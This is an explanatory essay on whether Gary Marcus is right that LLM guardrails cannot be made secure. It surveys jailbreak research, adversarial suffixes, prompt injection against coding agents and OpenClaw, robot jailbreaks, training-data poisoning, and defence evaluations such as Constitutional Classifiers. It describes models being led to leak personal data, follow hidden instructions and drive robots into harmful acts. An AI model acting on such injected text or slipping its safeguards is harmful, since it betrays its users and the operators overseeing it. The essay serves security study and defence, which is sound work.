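# Gary Marcus on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the security of large language models

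## What does Marcus claim about the security of language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. LLMs underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and most AI agents, which are programs that browse, run code and send messages on a user's behalf. The companies that sell them try to stop them from producing some kinds of output, such as malware or instructions for making weapons, but people have found ways around those restrictions for as long as the chatbots have been public. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued since early 2023 that nobody can make the restrictions reliable in systems built on LLMs.

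Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that an account of the mind needs the manipulation of symbols as well as neural networks. He thinks much the same about machines, and favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or structured knowledge. So he came to the security of chatbots with a diagnosis already in hand: they fail because they do not understand. He sets it out in a newsletter, Marcus on AI, where Marcus has more than 123,000 subscribers. (Rubin, in *AI Reading List*, records its earlier name, The Road to AI We Can Trust.)

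### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

After its basic training, a language model will continue an abusive text as readily as a recipe. Developers add the restraint afterwards, through what are usually called guardrails. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the chatbot to refuse some requests. Paid raters compare the model's answers, and the developer fits a second model to predict which answers they prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The company adds filters, separate programs that inspect the user's message, or the answer before the user sees it, and block what breaks the policy. It also writes system instructions, which precede every conversation and tell the model, for example, to discuss only the shop's own products. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adds further layers, from cleaning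 the training data to protecting the network on which the system runs. All the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), so Marcus's objections, if sound, apply to all of them.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its guardrails forbid. For example, a school might run a homework chatbot that is allowed to give hints but not full solutions. A pupil jailbreaks it by wording a request so that it writes out the full solution. The pupil is the attacker, and the school's policy is the target.

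In a prompt injection the user is the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the line as if the recruiter had written it. Rules against harmful content don't apply, because approving a CV is harmless in itself and the problem is that the instruction came from the candidate.

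The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in March 2024 that people kept using it for jailbreaks, which he insisted were different (Willison, 2024). By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. Usage has not settled, though. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

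Marcus calls nearly every attack a jailbreak. In *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese*, published in the autumn of 2024, he uses the term for an attack in which a user pastes in a scrambled prompt from a stranger and the chatbot then sends the user's personal details to that stranger. This attack turns the model against its own user, and better refusals would do little to prevent it. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters for his argument because some of his reasons apply to only one of them.

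### February 2023: guardrails without understanding

Marcus's *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* appeared on 11 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It begins by comparing ChatGPT with Galactica, a model that Meta released a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew within three days because users could get toxic text from it with almost no effort. Marcus attributes ChatGPT's survival to its guardrails, which he grants work most of the time. In a later interview, Tech Policy Press' *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he said OpenAI had done a good but not perfect job of adding them.

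Marcus argues that ChatGPT's output, including its refusals, depends only on "superficial similarity, defined over sequences of words". What matters is how the words of a request happen to match the text used to train the language model and the text used in its reinforcement learning. ChatGPT will refuse a request that resembles ones raters disapproved of, but it may answer the same request if unfamiliar wording removes the resemblance. On his account, nothing in the system considers whether violence is wrong. Marcus therefore predicts that OpenAI will patch the particular failures he publishes and that people will soon find others, because the patches are always superficial.

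Most of his evidence came from two people who had been red-teaming ChatGPT, or attacking it to expose its faults. Shira Eisenberg got it to produce violent text and wondered why it had not given its stock refusal. Shawn Oakley, a software engineer, spent a month getting it to produce conspiracy theories about political figures and a lot of medical misinformation, some of it citing studies that do not exist. Marcus withheld the details of Oakley's technique. He also reproduced a jailbreak by Roman Semenov, mostly profanity, which had drawn nearly 4 million views on Twitter that week.

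These examples show that the refusals could fail after two months of public use and repair, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Marcus's explanation, text similarity, would account for them, but so would a model that represents harm tolerably well and has had too little training on harmful requests placed inside respectable ones. People who clearly understand right and wrong also fall for confidence tricks. Evidence that surface changes that preserve meaning can flip a model's behaviour would favour Marcus's explanation. Some recent work points that way. Willison (2026) describes research in which a change nearly invisible to humans completely altered which speaker a model attributed a text to.

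An early test of the prediction came at the end of February 2023, after Microsoft had put new guardrails on its Bing chatbot. Marcus showed that the chatbot would still write misinformation useful to a troll farm, but he blurred out the ten or so lines of context that had led to the output. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, accused him of hiding how hard Bing was to trick. Marcus replied on 1 March that he had only been keeping the method from bad actors, and that within hours a 17-year-old had largely reproduced the result with a simpler prompt and no prior context. He added in a footnote that the student's output was more hedged and less potent than his own. This is a fairly good reply to Solana, but it tests the prediction on only one chatbot and one kind of output, with no record of how many attempts failed.

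### April 2024: no guarantees

By the spring of 2024, Marcus had far more evidence to cite, including *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which showed that machine-generated suffixes could make models comply with harmful requests. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a new method called many-shot jailbreaking that April, Marcus wrote a short post on the seemingly endless supply of such attacks. He argued that nobody knows all of them, and that developers patch some but there will very likely always be more.

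Marcus now argues that nobody can issue strong guarantees about LLMs because nobody knows exactly how they work. He had touched on this in February 2023, when he doubted that anyone would ever fully understand these systems, but his main complaint then was that the models do not understand what they are doing. Progress on one of these problems need not help with the other. Researchers might learn to read a model's workings in detail and find no moral understanding there, or a model might acquire something very like moral understanding while its workings stayed opaque.

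Marcus also notes that ordinary security practice is to keep a system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it, as small as possible. He writes that with LLMs the attack surface "appears to be infinite". It is strictly finite, because every model has a maximum input length, but Vassilev observes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string that fits.

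However, a huge number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system insecure. The search box on a shop's website also accepts more strings than anyone could test. Attackers used to break into databases through such boxes by typing commands where the program expected a name, which is called SQL injection. David C explains that programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the typed text to the database in a form that can never be treated as a command, whatever the text contains.

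The argument therefore depends on whether an LLM allows a guarantee of this sort, and others have made that case better than Marcus did. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could command the switch by whistling. A new system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel, but an LLM has no separate channel. David C writes that inside an LLM there is only ever the "next token", the next fragment of text to predict, and that developers who mark some of the text as data are adding a distinction the model does not make.

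This is a strong argument about prompt injection, but it does not apply to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who already has the right to give instructions, so a separate channel for commands would not help.

### The argument in steps

Marcus never lays his reasoning out formally, but the two posts together come to something like this:

1. A model's guardrails respond to how closely a request resembles examples from training, and involve no understanding of harm.
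2. People can word a harmful request in endlessly many ways, while developers can prepare for only a finite number.
3. So some wordings will always get past the guardrails, and a patch for the known ones leaves others.
4. Nobody understands LLMs well enough to guarantee that a given system has no such gaps.
5. A system without that guarantee is not secure enough for general use, least of all with access to people's devices.
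6. So LLMs can never be secure enough to use.

Step 3 needs a further premise, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. A chatbot that refuses every request, for example, blocks all the harmful ones, but it is useless. Marcus must also assume that guardrails have to let legitimate requests through, and that there is no clear line between legitimate and harmful requests. Both assumptions seem right. Vassilev gives the example of a request to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use, which might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

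Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also offers a mathematical proof of step 3. In June 2026, NIST presented it as showing that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a version due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless padding. For a prompt *x* in that set and a number *n*, Vassilev considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many algorithms have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. If a checker could verify it for one of them, a short program could search through all prompts and all proofs and print the first prompt for which the checker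 approves a proof. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a constant, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. But it would print a prompt that no algorithm that short can print, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The statement concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, which a filter does not need to know in order to block it. In fact, *x* comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The chatbot that refuses everything is again a counterexample to the broad reading, because its guardrail is finite and no prompt gets past it. The theorem alone does not show that "some prompt will always get through". For that, Vassilev relies on the ambiguity of language, an argument that does not depend on Gödel. Step 3 is plausible, but it rests on that ambiguity and on the record of attacks. The proof would be awkward for Marcus to cite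 in any case, since Vassilev also applies it to neurosymbolic systems.

### Three claims in one

Marcus tends to move very quickly from the claim that present guardrails fail to the claims that no patch will ever make LLMs fully secure and that they can never be secure enough to use. Around January 2025, in *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, he made all three claims in a few lines. He quoted a Microsoft paper's statement that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", mentioned "easily jailbroken AI agents", and then called the British government's plan to spread AI through society a huge mistake. But the third claim doesn't follow from the second, because the work of securing Windows will never be complete either, and offices still run on it.

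Marcus's claim that present guardrails fail is the easiest of these to test. If the claim is only that guardrails are imperfect, one repeatable bypass of a model on sale is enough to support it. If the claim is that they are nearly worthless, we need to know how often attacks succeed, how much effort and money they take, and whether the output is useful to a criminal. The Star quotes a security startup's view that determined people can bypass the controls, "sometimes without significant effort", so it matters how often "sometimes" is. It also matters how many kinds of forbidden request a bypass works for. Willison (2026) reports that when a jailbreak of one of Anthropic's models led to US government involvement in June 2026, the company classed it as potentially narrow. Anthropic also maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden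 request, against its Claude Mythos model. A narrow bypass shows only that a guardrail has a gap, but a universal one that was easy to find and slow to fix would come close to showing that the guardrail is worthless. A model that skilled attackers with time and money mostly failed to break would count against Marcus.

Marcus was early to claim that no patch will ever be complete, and developers now agree with him. A list of broken defences can't strictly prove the claim, but a long run of them, each beaten by attackers who knew how it worked, makes it likely to be true. A guarantee that covers all inputs at once, like the one parameterised queries give for databases, would refute it. Nobody has one for an LLM, and few people in the field seem to expect one. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a cure of that kind. According to Pillar Security's *The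 Fable recall puts the spotlight in the wrong place*, Anthropic does not believe anyone can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and it expects universal jailbreaks to surface eventually.

Whether LLMs can ever be secure enough to use is a separate question, and the answer depends on the use. The people who agree with Marcus that the patching will never end do not draw his conclusion. NIST quotes Vassilev as wanting constant red-teaming, constant updates and quick recovery, until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. David C tells organisations to reduce the risk and its impact, and to consider doing without an LLM where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, a tool that summarises published recipes will be acceptable, but one that can move money may not be. To support his sweeping claim, Marcus would need to show that losses outweigh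 benefits even in modest and carefully built applications. Years of use in which attacks got through but did little damage would be evidence against it.

Marcus's wording in April 2024 allows a narrower claim. He accepted that the missing guarantees "would be fine if LLMs were kept in the lab", but said he was more worried each day about hundreds of millions of people using them and about the promise of agents with nearly full access to people's devices. Incidents could support or refute a claim about that kind of access. He drops the qualification at the end of the same post, where he writes that secure, trustworthy AI could be a great thing but that LLMs "will never be that".

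## Does the published attack research support him?

Until the summer of 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, thinking up a disguise for a forbidden request and trying it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for an adversarial suffix, a piece of machine-generated text that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a request. They wanted suffixes that would work on many different requests, and on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see. If they succeeded, producing new jailbreaks would no longer depend on human ingenuity.

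### The suffix study

The team wrote 500 harmful instructions as a benchmark and ran the search on small open models, which anyone can download and inspect. One suffix, developed on 25 instructions, got Vicuna-7B to comply with 98 of 100 others. Another got Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 84 of 100. The researchers then tested five commercial models on 388 instructions, using suffixes made on Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco. They counted any reasonable attempt to carry out an instruction as a success.

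| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the fairest measure of the danger, since a real attacker can also keep trying. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues give 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the discrepancy. PaLM-2's figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and needed only one to comply.

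In *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the Center for AI Safety called guardrails "almost useless" against the new attack and wrote that the suffixes make any model's controls fail. That fairly describes GPT-3.5, but Claude 2 resisted the attack on about 380 of the 388 instructions. All five models are LLMs, so a flaw common to all LLMs cannot explain why the attack succeeded forty times as often on one as on another. The difference came from something the developers did or something the attackers lacked.

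Zou and colleagues suspected the latter. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a sort of copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks carry over best between a model and its copies. Nobody had made the suffixes for Claude. The researchers also got Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adding a manual step. With GPT-3.5, one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each instruction that had failed, after which nearly all the instructions succeeded. So the 2.1% measures how well attacks built for other models worked on Claude 2, and is much weaker evidence of how it would fare against an attack built for it.

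Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected their particular strings to stop working. But they wrote on the project's web page that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the general problem. Ten years of work on similar attacks in computer vision had not done so, and they thought it possible that "the very nature of deep learning models makes such threats inevitable". Marcus makes the same claim without the qualification when he says that no patch will ever be complete.

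### The studies Marcus cites

Marcus built his own case on other attacks. His April 2024 post *an unending array of jailbreaking* mentions one that sometimes extracts private information, another that gets past guardrails, and Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking. He acknowledged that many systems may already have patched the second.

His "Swiss cheese" post that autumn added two studies. In the first, researchers from the University of California, San Diego and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore produced the scrambled prompts that make a chatbot send a user's details to a stranger. They tested the attack by uploading a CV to chatbots, and got back the personal information in it. The prompt is gibberish to a human, but it works on the model just as the plain-English version does. Marcus quotes one of the researchers, who told WIRED it was almost "as if there is a different language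 that the model understands".

The result suggests that users can't be relied on to spot a malicious prompt by reading it. It also fits poorly with Marcus's 2023 view that ChatGPT's output depends on superficial similarity between sequences of words, because the scrambled prompt shares hardly any words with the original. The model seems to respond to something less superficial than shared words, though not to what a person would respond to.

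The second study came from the University of Pennsylvania. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that an automated attack succeeded every time against three systems: a Unitree robot dog, a wheeled robot from Clearpath and a self-driving simulator from Nvidia. The attack took days to reach that rate. It got the driving system to run into pedestrians and the robot dog to look for places where a bomb would do the most harm. The researchers had full access to the simulator's code but could only exchange messages with the dog, so keeping the dog's software secret did not prevent the attack.

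The perfect score shows that these three products were highly vulnerable in 2024, but not that a better guarded robot would be. The researchers said they were not asking anyone to stop putting LLMs in robots. Hakki Sevil, a roboticist at the University of West Florida who was not involved in the study, is closer to Marcus's view. He told Choi that even advanced LLMs lack "real understanding of context or consequences". But he thinks further research can supply the missing awareness of context, which Marcus does not expect of LLMs.

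In January 2025 Marcus cited *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's staff attacked the company's own products. He quoted the headings of the last two lessons and took them as an admission: "Even Microsoft sees it." The text under those headings is in one respect harsher than his own criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that anyone who gives an LLM untrusted text must assume it could produce any output, including any private information it holds. They add that jailbreaking most models is cheap.

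However, Marcus's post leaves out their conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that no computer system is foolproof, so security should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, along with regulation, and expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a bug in which an over-long input spills into memory that the program uses for something else. Buffer overflows were a widespread problem in the early 2000s, and engineers have largely contained them without eliminating them. The comparison is open to doubt. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer it as a belief, and Microsoft sells the products in question. Also, a program can check the length of an input exactly, but nobody has an exact check for whether a sentence is an instruction.

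In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus (2025) discusses a different kind of attack, in which somebody alters a model's training. In one experiment, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues had a model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to favour owls too, though the sequences contained no reference to owls. In another, they trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to state facts as if it were the 19th century. Marcus concludes that we will never be able to patch "what is likely to be an endless list of vulnerabilities".

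These attacks work through training, so they are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections. The attacker has to get access to the training data or persuade someone to use a model he has trained, and a user typing into a chatbot can do neither. The experiments therefore show more ways to corrupt an LLM, but they don't test how well guardrails stand up to users. They also don't clearly support Marcus's description of LLMs as "superficial correlation machines" in his post. A model that gets from old bird names to the telegraph as a recent invention has to have linked the names to a period and the period to its technology, which is a strange inference to act on but not a superficial one.

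### Twelve broken defences

Most of this research attacks models as their makers sold them. Defences that researchers designed specifically to stop such attacks are a harder test of Marcus's view, and the evidence there firmly supports him. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

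No type of defence did well. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks had beaten these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Among filters that scan text for attacks, Google's Model Armor failed more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard did best, failing 71% of the time. MELON, which relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know about the check and 95% of the time against one who did.

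The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who between them succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where the humans and the automated search could be compared, the search succeeded 69% of the time. Many of the winning texts looked like ordinary office messages. Nasr and colleagues think filters could not catch them without also blocking a lot of innocent text, which is the difficulty Marcus's argument depends on.

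Nasr and colleagues, however, count a defence as broken even if defeating it takes a cluster of processors a day. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and say outright that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. This standard is normal in cryptography, where a good cipher would hold out for longer than anyone could wait. The 90% figures therefore don't measure how often a shop or a hospital will suffer a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attackers, and hope that better testing will make reliable defences more likely.

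### Why the defences fail

The best explanation of prompt injection so far is in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2026). A chatbot's software labels each stretch of text with its source, such as the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning, and the label is supposed to determine how much authority the text has. Ye and colleagues asked whether the model goes by the labels at all, or by how the text sounds.

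The researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to estimate which source the model takes a piece of text to have. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so it could learn only the labels' effect. Then they gave four open models text that sounded like a user's but was labeled as outside data. The label made little difference, as the probe still assigned a 76% to 88% probability that the models took the text to be from a user.

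They also tested an attack of this type, in which text imitates the model's own reasoning. It raised six OpenAI models' compliance with harmful requests from at most 4% to between 17% and more than 80%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When the researchers reworded the text to make the same argument in a different style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% where it measured the most.

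This research supports Marcus's diagnosis much better than anything he had in 2023. Ye and colleagues find that style outweighs both labels and meaning when a model identifies who is speaking. They conclude that present defences memorise familiar attacks, which leaves developers playing "perpetual whack-a-mole", much as he predicted. Their diagnosis differs slightly from his, because Marcus said that models fail to understand harm, and a model that did understand harm could still lose track of who is speaking.

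Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes an MIT Technology Review report that says the researchers argue full security is impossible. The paper does not prove this. It leaves open how design and training might give models a clean internal separation between sources, and calls for defences that achieve one. Ye's forecast to the magazine was that there was "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". The internal measurements come from four models of moderate size, although the researchers say they have since seen similar attack results on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

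### Constitutional Classifiers

The most serious evidence against Marcus comes from Anthropic, and concerns a narrower problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that read what goes into a model and what comes out. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on them. The forbidden topics concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that the output filter mitigates both the 2023 suffix attack and many-shot jailbreaking. (Willison, wondering in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the suffixes, pointed to this line of work.)

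Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to look for one. It had to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In more than 3,000 hours nobody managed all ten, though some participants did extract harmful information. The prototype they attacked refused too many innocent requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a more practical version with automated attacks, and it blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without filters. This version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

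A year later Anthropic reported that further testing had broken a version of the original design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare it with three successors, this time using eight questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets detailed answers to more than five questions, and universal if it gets detailed answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
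|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours each to find. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours. The final system clearly uses less computation, but the gain in security is less certain than it appears from the table. If the final system were no safer than the original, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk attacks on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The zero for universal jailbreaks is also inconclusive. The two-stage filter has a zero too, yet Cunningham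 and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even with those deductions, the results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's phrase "almost no effective guardrails". An attack that once took an afternoon may now take one or more working weeks, and may produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but its score dropped to 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks that had beaten the original filters.

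### Does it follow that no defence can be reliable?

Marcus concludes from a long record of broken defences that LLMs will never be secure. Such a record can support a general conclusion if the failures share a permanent cause. For prompt injection, Ye and colleagues have made some progress towards finding a common cause, but they leave open whether it is permanent.

One theoretical result on jailbreaks would help Marcus more than anything he cites. Bullwinkel and colleagues refer to work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Since training makes harmful output rarer without eliminating it, training alone can never prevent every jailbreak. But the result covers only the model itself, and a filter can still stop the output before it reaches the user. The result also doesn't show that anyone can find the prompt, or that it fits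 within the maximum length the model accepts.

Adding filters does not guarantee security either. Sharma and colleagues use Marcus's "Swiss cheese" image for the opposite purpose. In safety engineering, it describes layers of defence that each have holes but work together because the holes rarely line up. An attacker can look for the place where they do, and Nasr and colleagues got past several guardrails in combination. How well the layers work together depends largely on whether they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of the model's internal state and a separate filter overlapped less in their judgements than two separate filters did, and that combining the probe and the filter let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

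So "no defence can be reliable" is probably true if "reliable" means that no attack will ever succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a defence good enough once breaking it takes more work than the result is worth. By that measure, 30 hours of skilled work is plenty to protect a recipe for a stink bomb, but it may not deter a group that wants a nerve agent. Also, only the person who finds the attack has to do that work, and everyone he shares it with can use it until the company notices and repairs the gap.

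Companies are at least well placed to notice jailbreaks, because the attacker has to practise on the system he wants to break, and thousands of suspicious requests from one account are easy to spot. Someone planning a prompt injection can practise on his own account or his own copy of a similar model, then put the finished text on a web page and wait for other people's models to read it. He is harder to obstruct, unless the defence limits what the model can do after it has read the page.

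## Why does he say agents make it worse, and would a different design help?

A software developer got a car dealership's chatbot to offer a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar and say the offer was legally binding. By Willison's test this was a prompt injection, because a stranger's text overrode the dealer's. It made the dealer look foolish, but the chatbot could only write text, and a person would still have had to hand over the car.

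No human has to act on an agent's output, because the software around the model treats part of it as commands and runs them with whatever access the user has granted. An attacker who can get a chatbot to write a silly sentence can try to get an agent to write a command that installs a program or uploads a file, and the computer will run it. *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, an August 2025 post by Marcus and Nathan Hamiel, begins with the car and goes on to describe this danger. Hamiel is a senior director of research at the security company Kudelski Security and leads the AI track at Black Hat, the Las Vegas security conference where Marcus got to know him that month.

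### Attacks on coding agents

Marcus had been warning about LLM security for more than two years, but he writes that until Black Hat he had no idea how serious the problems were. The talk that alarmed him most, by Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia, was about coding agents, which write, install and run software for programmers. These agents read a lot of material published by strangers, especially on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Lynch and Harang showed that an attacker can, without ever contacting the victim, leave instructions in such material where a person is unlikely to notice them. An agent that picks up the instructions may then follow them on the programmer's own machine.

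Attackers most want remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on somebody else's computer. To show how much harm this can do, Marcus and Hamiel cite WannaCry, ransomware that exploited a flaw of this kind in Windows. It did an estimated $4 billion of damage and left hospitals unable to treat patients. WannaCry did not need a language model, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to allow remote code execution.

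Cursor, a popular coding tool, has a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking for confirmation. Nvidia advised everyone to switch it off. Marcus and Hamiel suspect that many users won't, because the mode is fast. They also doubt that confirmation helps much, since a programmer in a hurry may approve a change without reading it, much as people accept terms of service. That sounds right, though they give no figures for how often it happens.

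The most dramatic case in the post is an attack by Hamiel and his co-presenter, Nils Amiet, on CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review code. It is the most installed AI app on both GitHub and its rival GitLab. The attack let them read and change more than a million code repositories. A criminal with that access could have put malware into a widely used library, and every program built on that library would then have contained it. After Hamiel and Amiet reported the flaw, CodeRabbit and another company, Qodo, fixed it, but some vendors never replied.

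However, CodeRabbit's language model hardly mattered in this case, because nobody had to fool it. As the post describes it, CodeRabbit ran other tools on its customers' code, and a configuration file placed among that code could make one of them run an outsider's program. That program could then read the service's secret keys, which gave access to the repositories. A review service without any AI would have had the same vulnerability if it had run the same tools with the same permissions, and a model with perfect understanding would not have fixed it. The case does support another complaint in the post, that developers give AI tools far more access than they should because it is convenient.

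### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Early in 2026, the same kind of access spread well beyond professional programmers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and acts without waiting to be asked. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the owner's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, browser and chat apps. On 1 February, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Marcus told readers who cared about their security or privacy not to use it. He added that they shouldn't type a password on a friend's machine that had it installed.

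Hamiel had told Marcus that such agents operate "as you" and sit above the protections of the operating system and the browser. A phone keeps its apps apart so a dubious game can't read data in the banking app. People install an agent that operates all their apps because it can carry information across those barriers.

As early as May 2023, Marcus warned the US Senate that AutoGPT, an early agent that had direct access to the internet and could write code, might have drastic security consequences that were hard to predict. AutoGPT did little harm, because it got stuck in loops and people lost patience with it. The warning became urgent only once agents worked well enough for people to keep using them.

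His post also called Moltbook "an accident waiting to happen". Moltbook is a forum where agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, post messages and reply to each other while humans are only supposed to watch. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that it took minutes to find that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. It also showed that about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each.

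The cause was a single wrong setting in the database. Moltbook's founder had boasted that AI wrote all the code, so AI may have contributed to the error, but again nobody needed to trick a language model to get in. Moltbook's team closed the last of the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, credits Marcus with raising the alarm before Wiz published, although Marcus's post already mentions a report by the news site 404 Media of a major vulnerability.

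The leak matters to Marcus's argument mainly because outsiders could change posts. An attacker could have put instructions into messages that thousands of agents read, and Roytburg points out that many of those agents had access to their owners' files and passwords. Wiz altered posts only as a test, so nobody knows how many agents would have followed such instructions.

The site also had real injections. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in the first 72 hours, and reports that researchers traced most of the activity they observed to one actor. The count is of attempts and doesn't show how many worked. The clearest danger to users came from malicious add-ons. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 had appeared within days, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools, and by late February Tran wrote of hundreds. One of the 14 reached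 the front page of the add-on site and tricked users into running a harmful command themselves, which makes it a traditional trojan that deceives the person rather than the model. OpenClaw's first weeks therefore gave Marcus good evidence that people will give an agent access to nearly everything they have, but much weaker evidence that prompt injection was already harming them.

### Is the problem understanding, or the shared channel?

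Marcus traces these dangers to the models' lack of understanding. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents "lack the capacity and imperative to evaluate the consequences of their actions". That December he described the trouble with LLMs as "statistics without comprehension", and cited a University of Washington experiment in which an irrelevant word influenced a model's answer. If you tell a model that a man likes yellow and ask what he does for a living, it is more likely than chance to answer that he drives a school bus.

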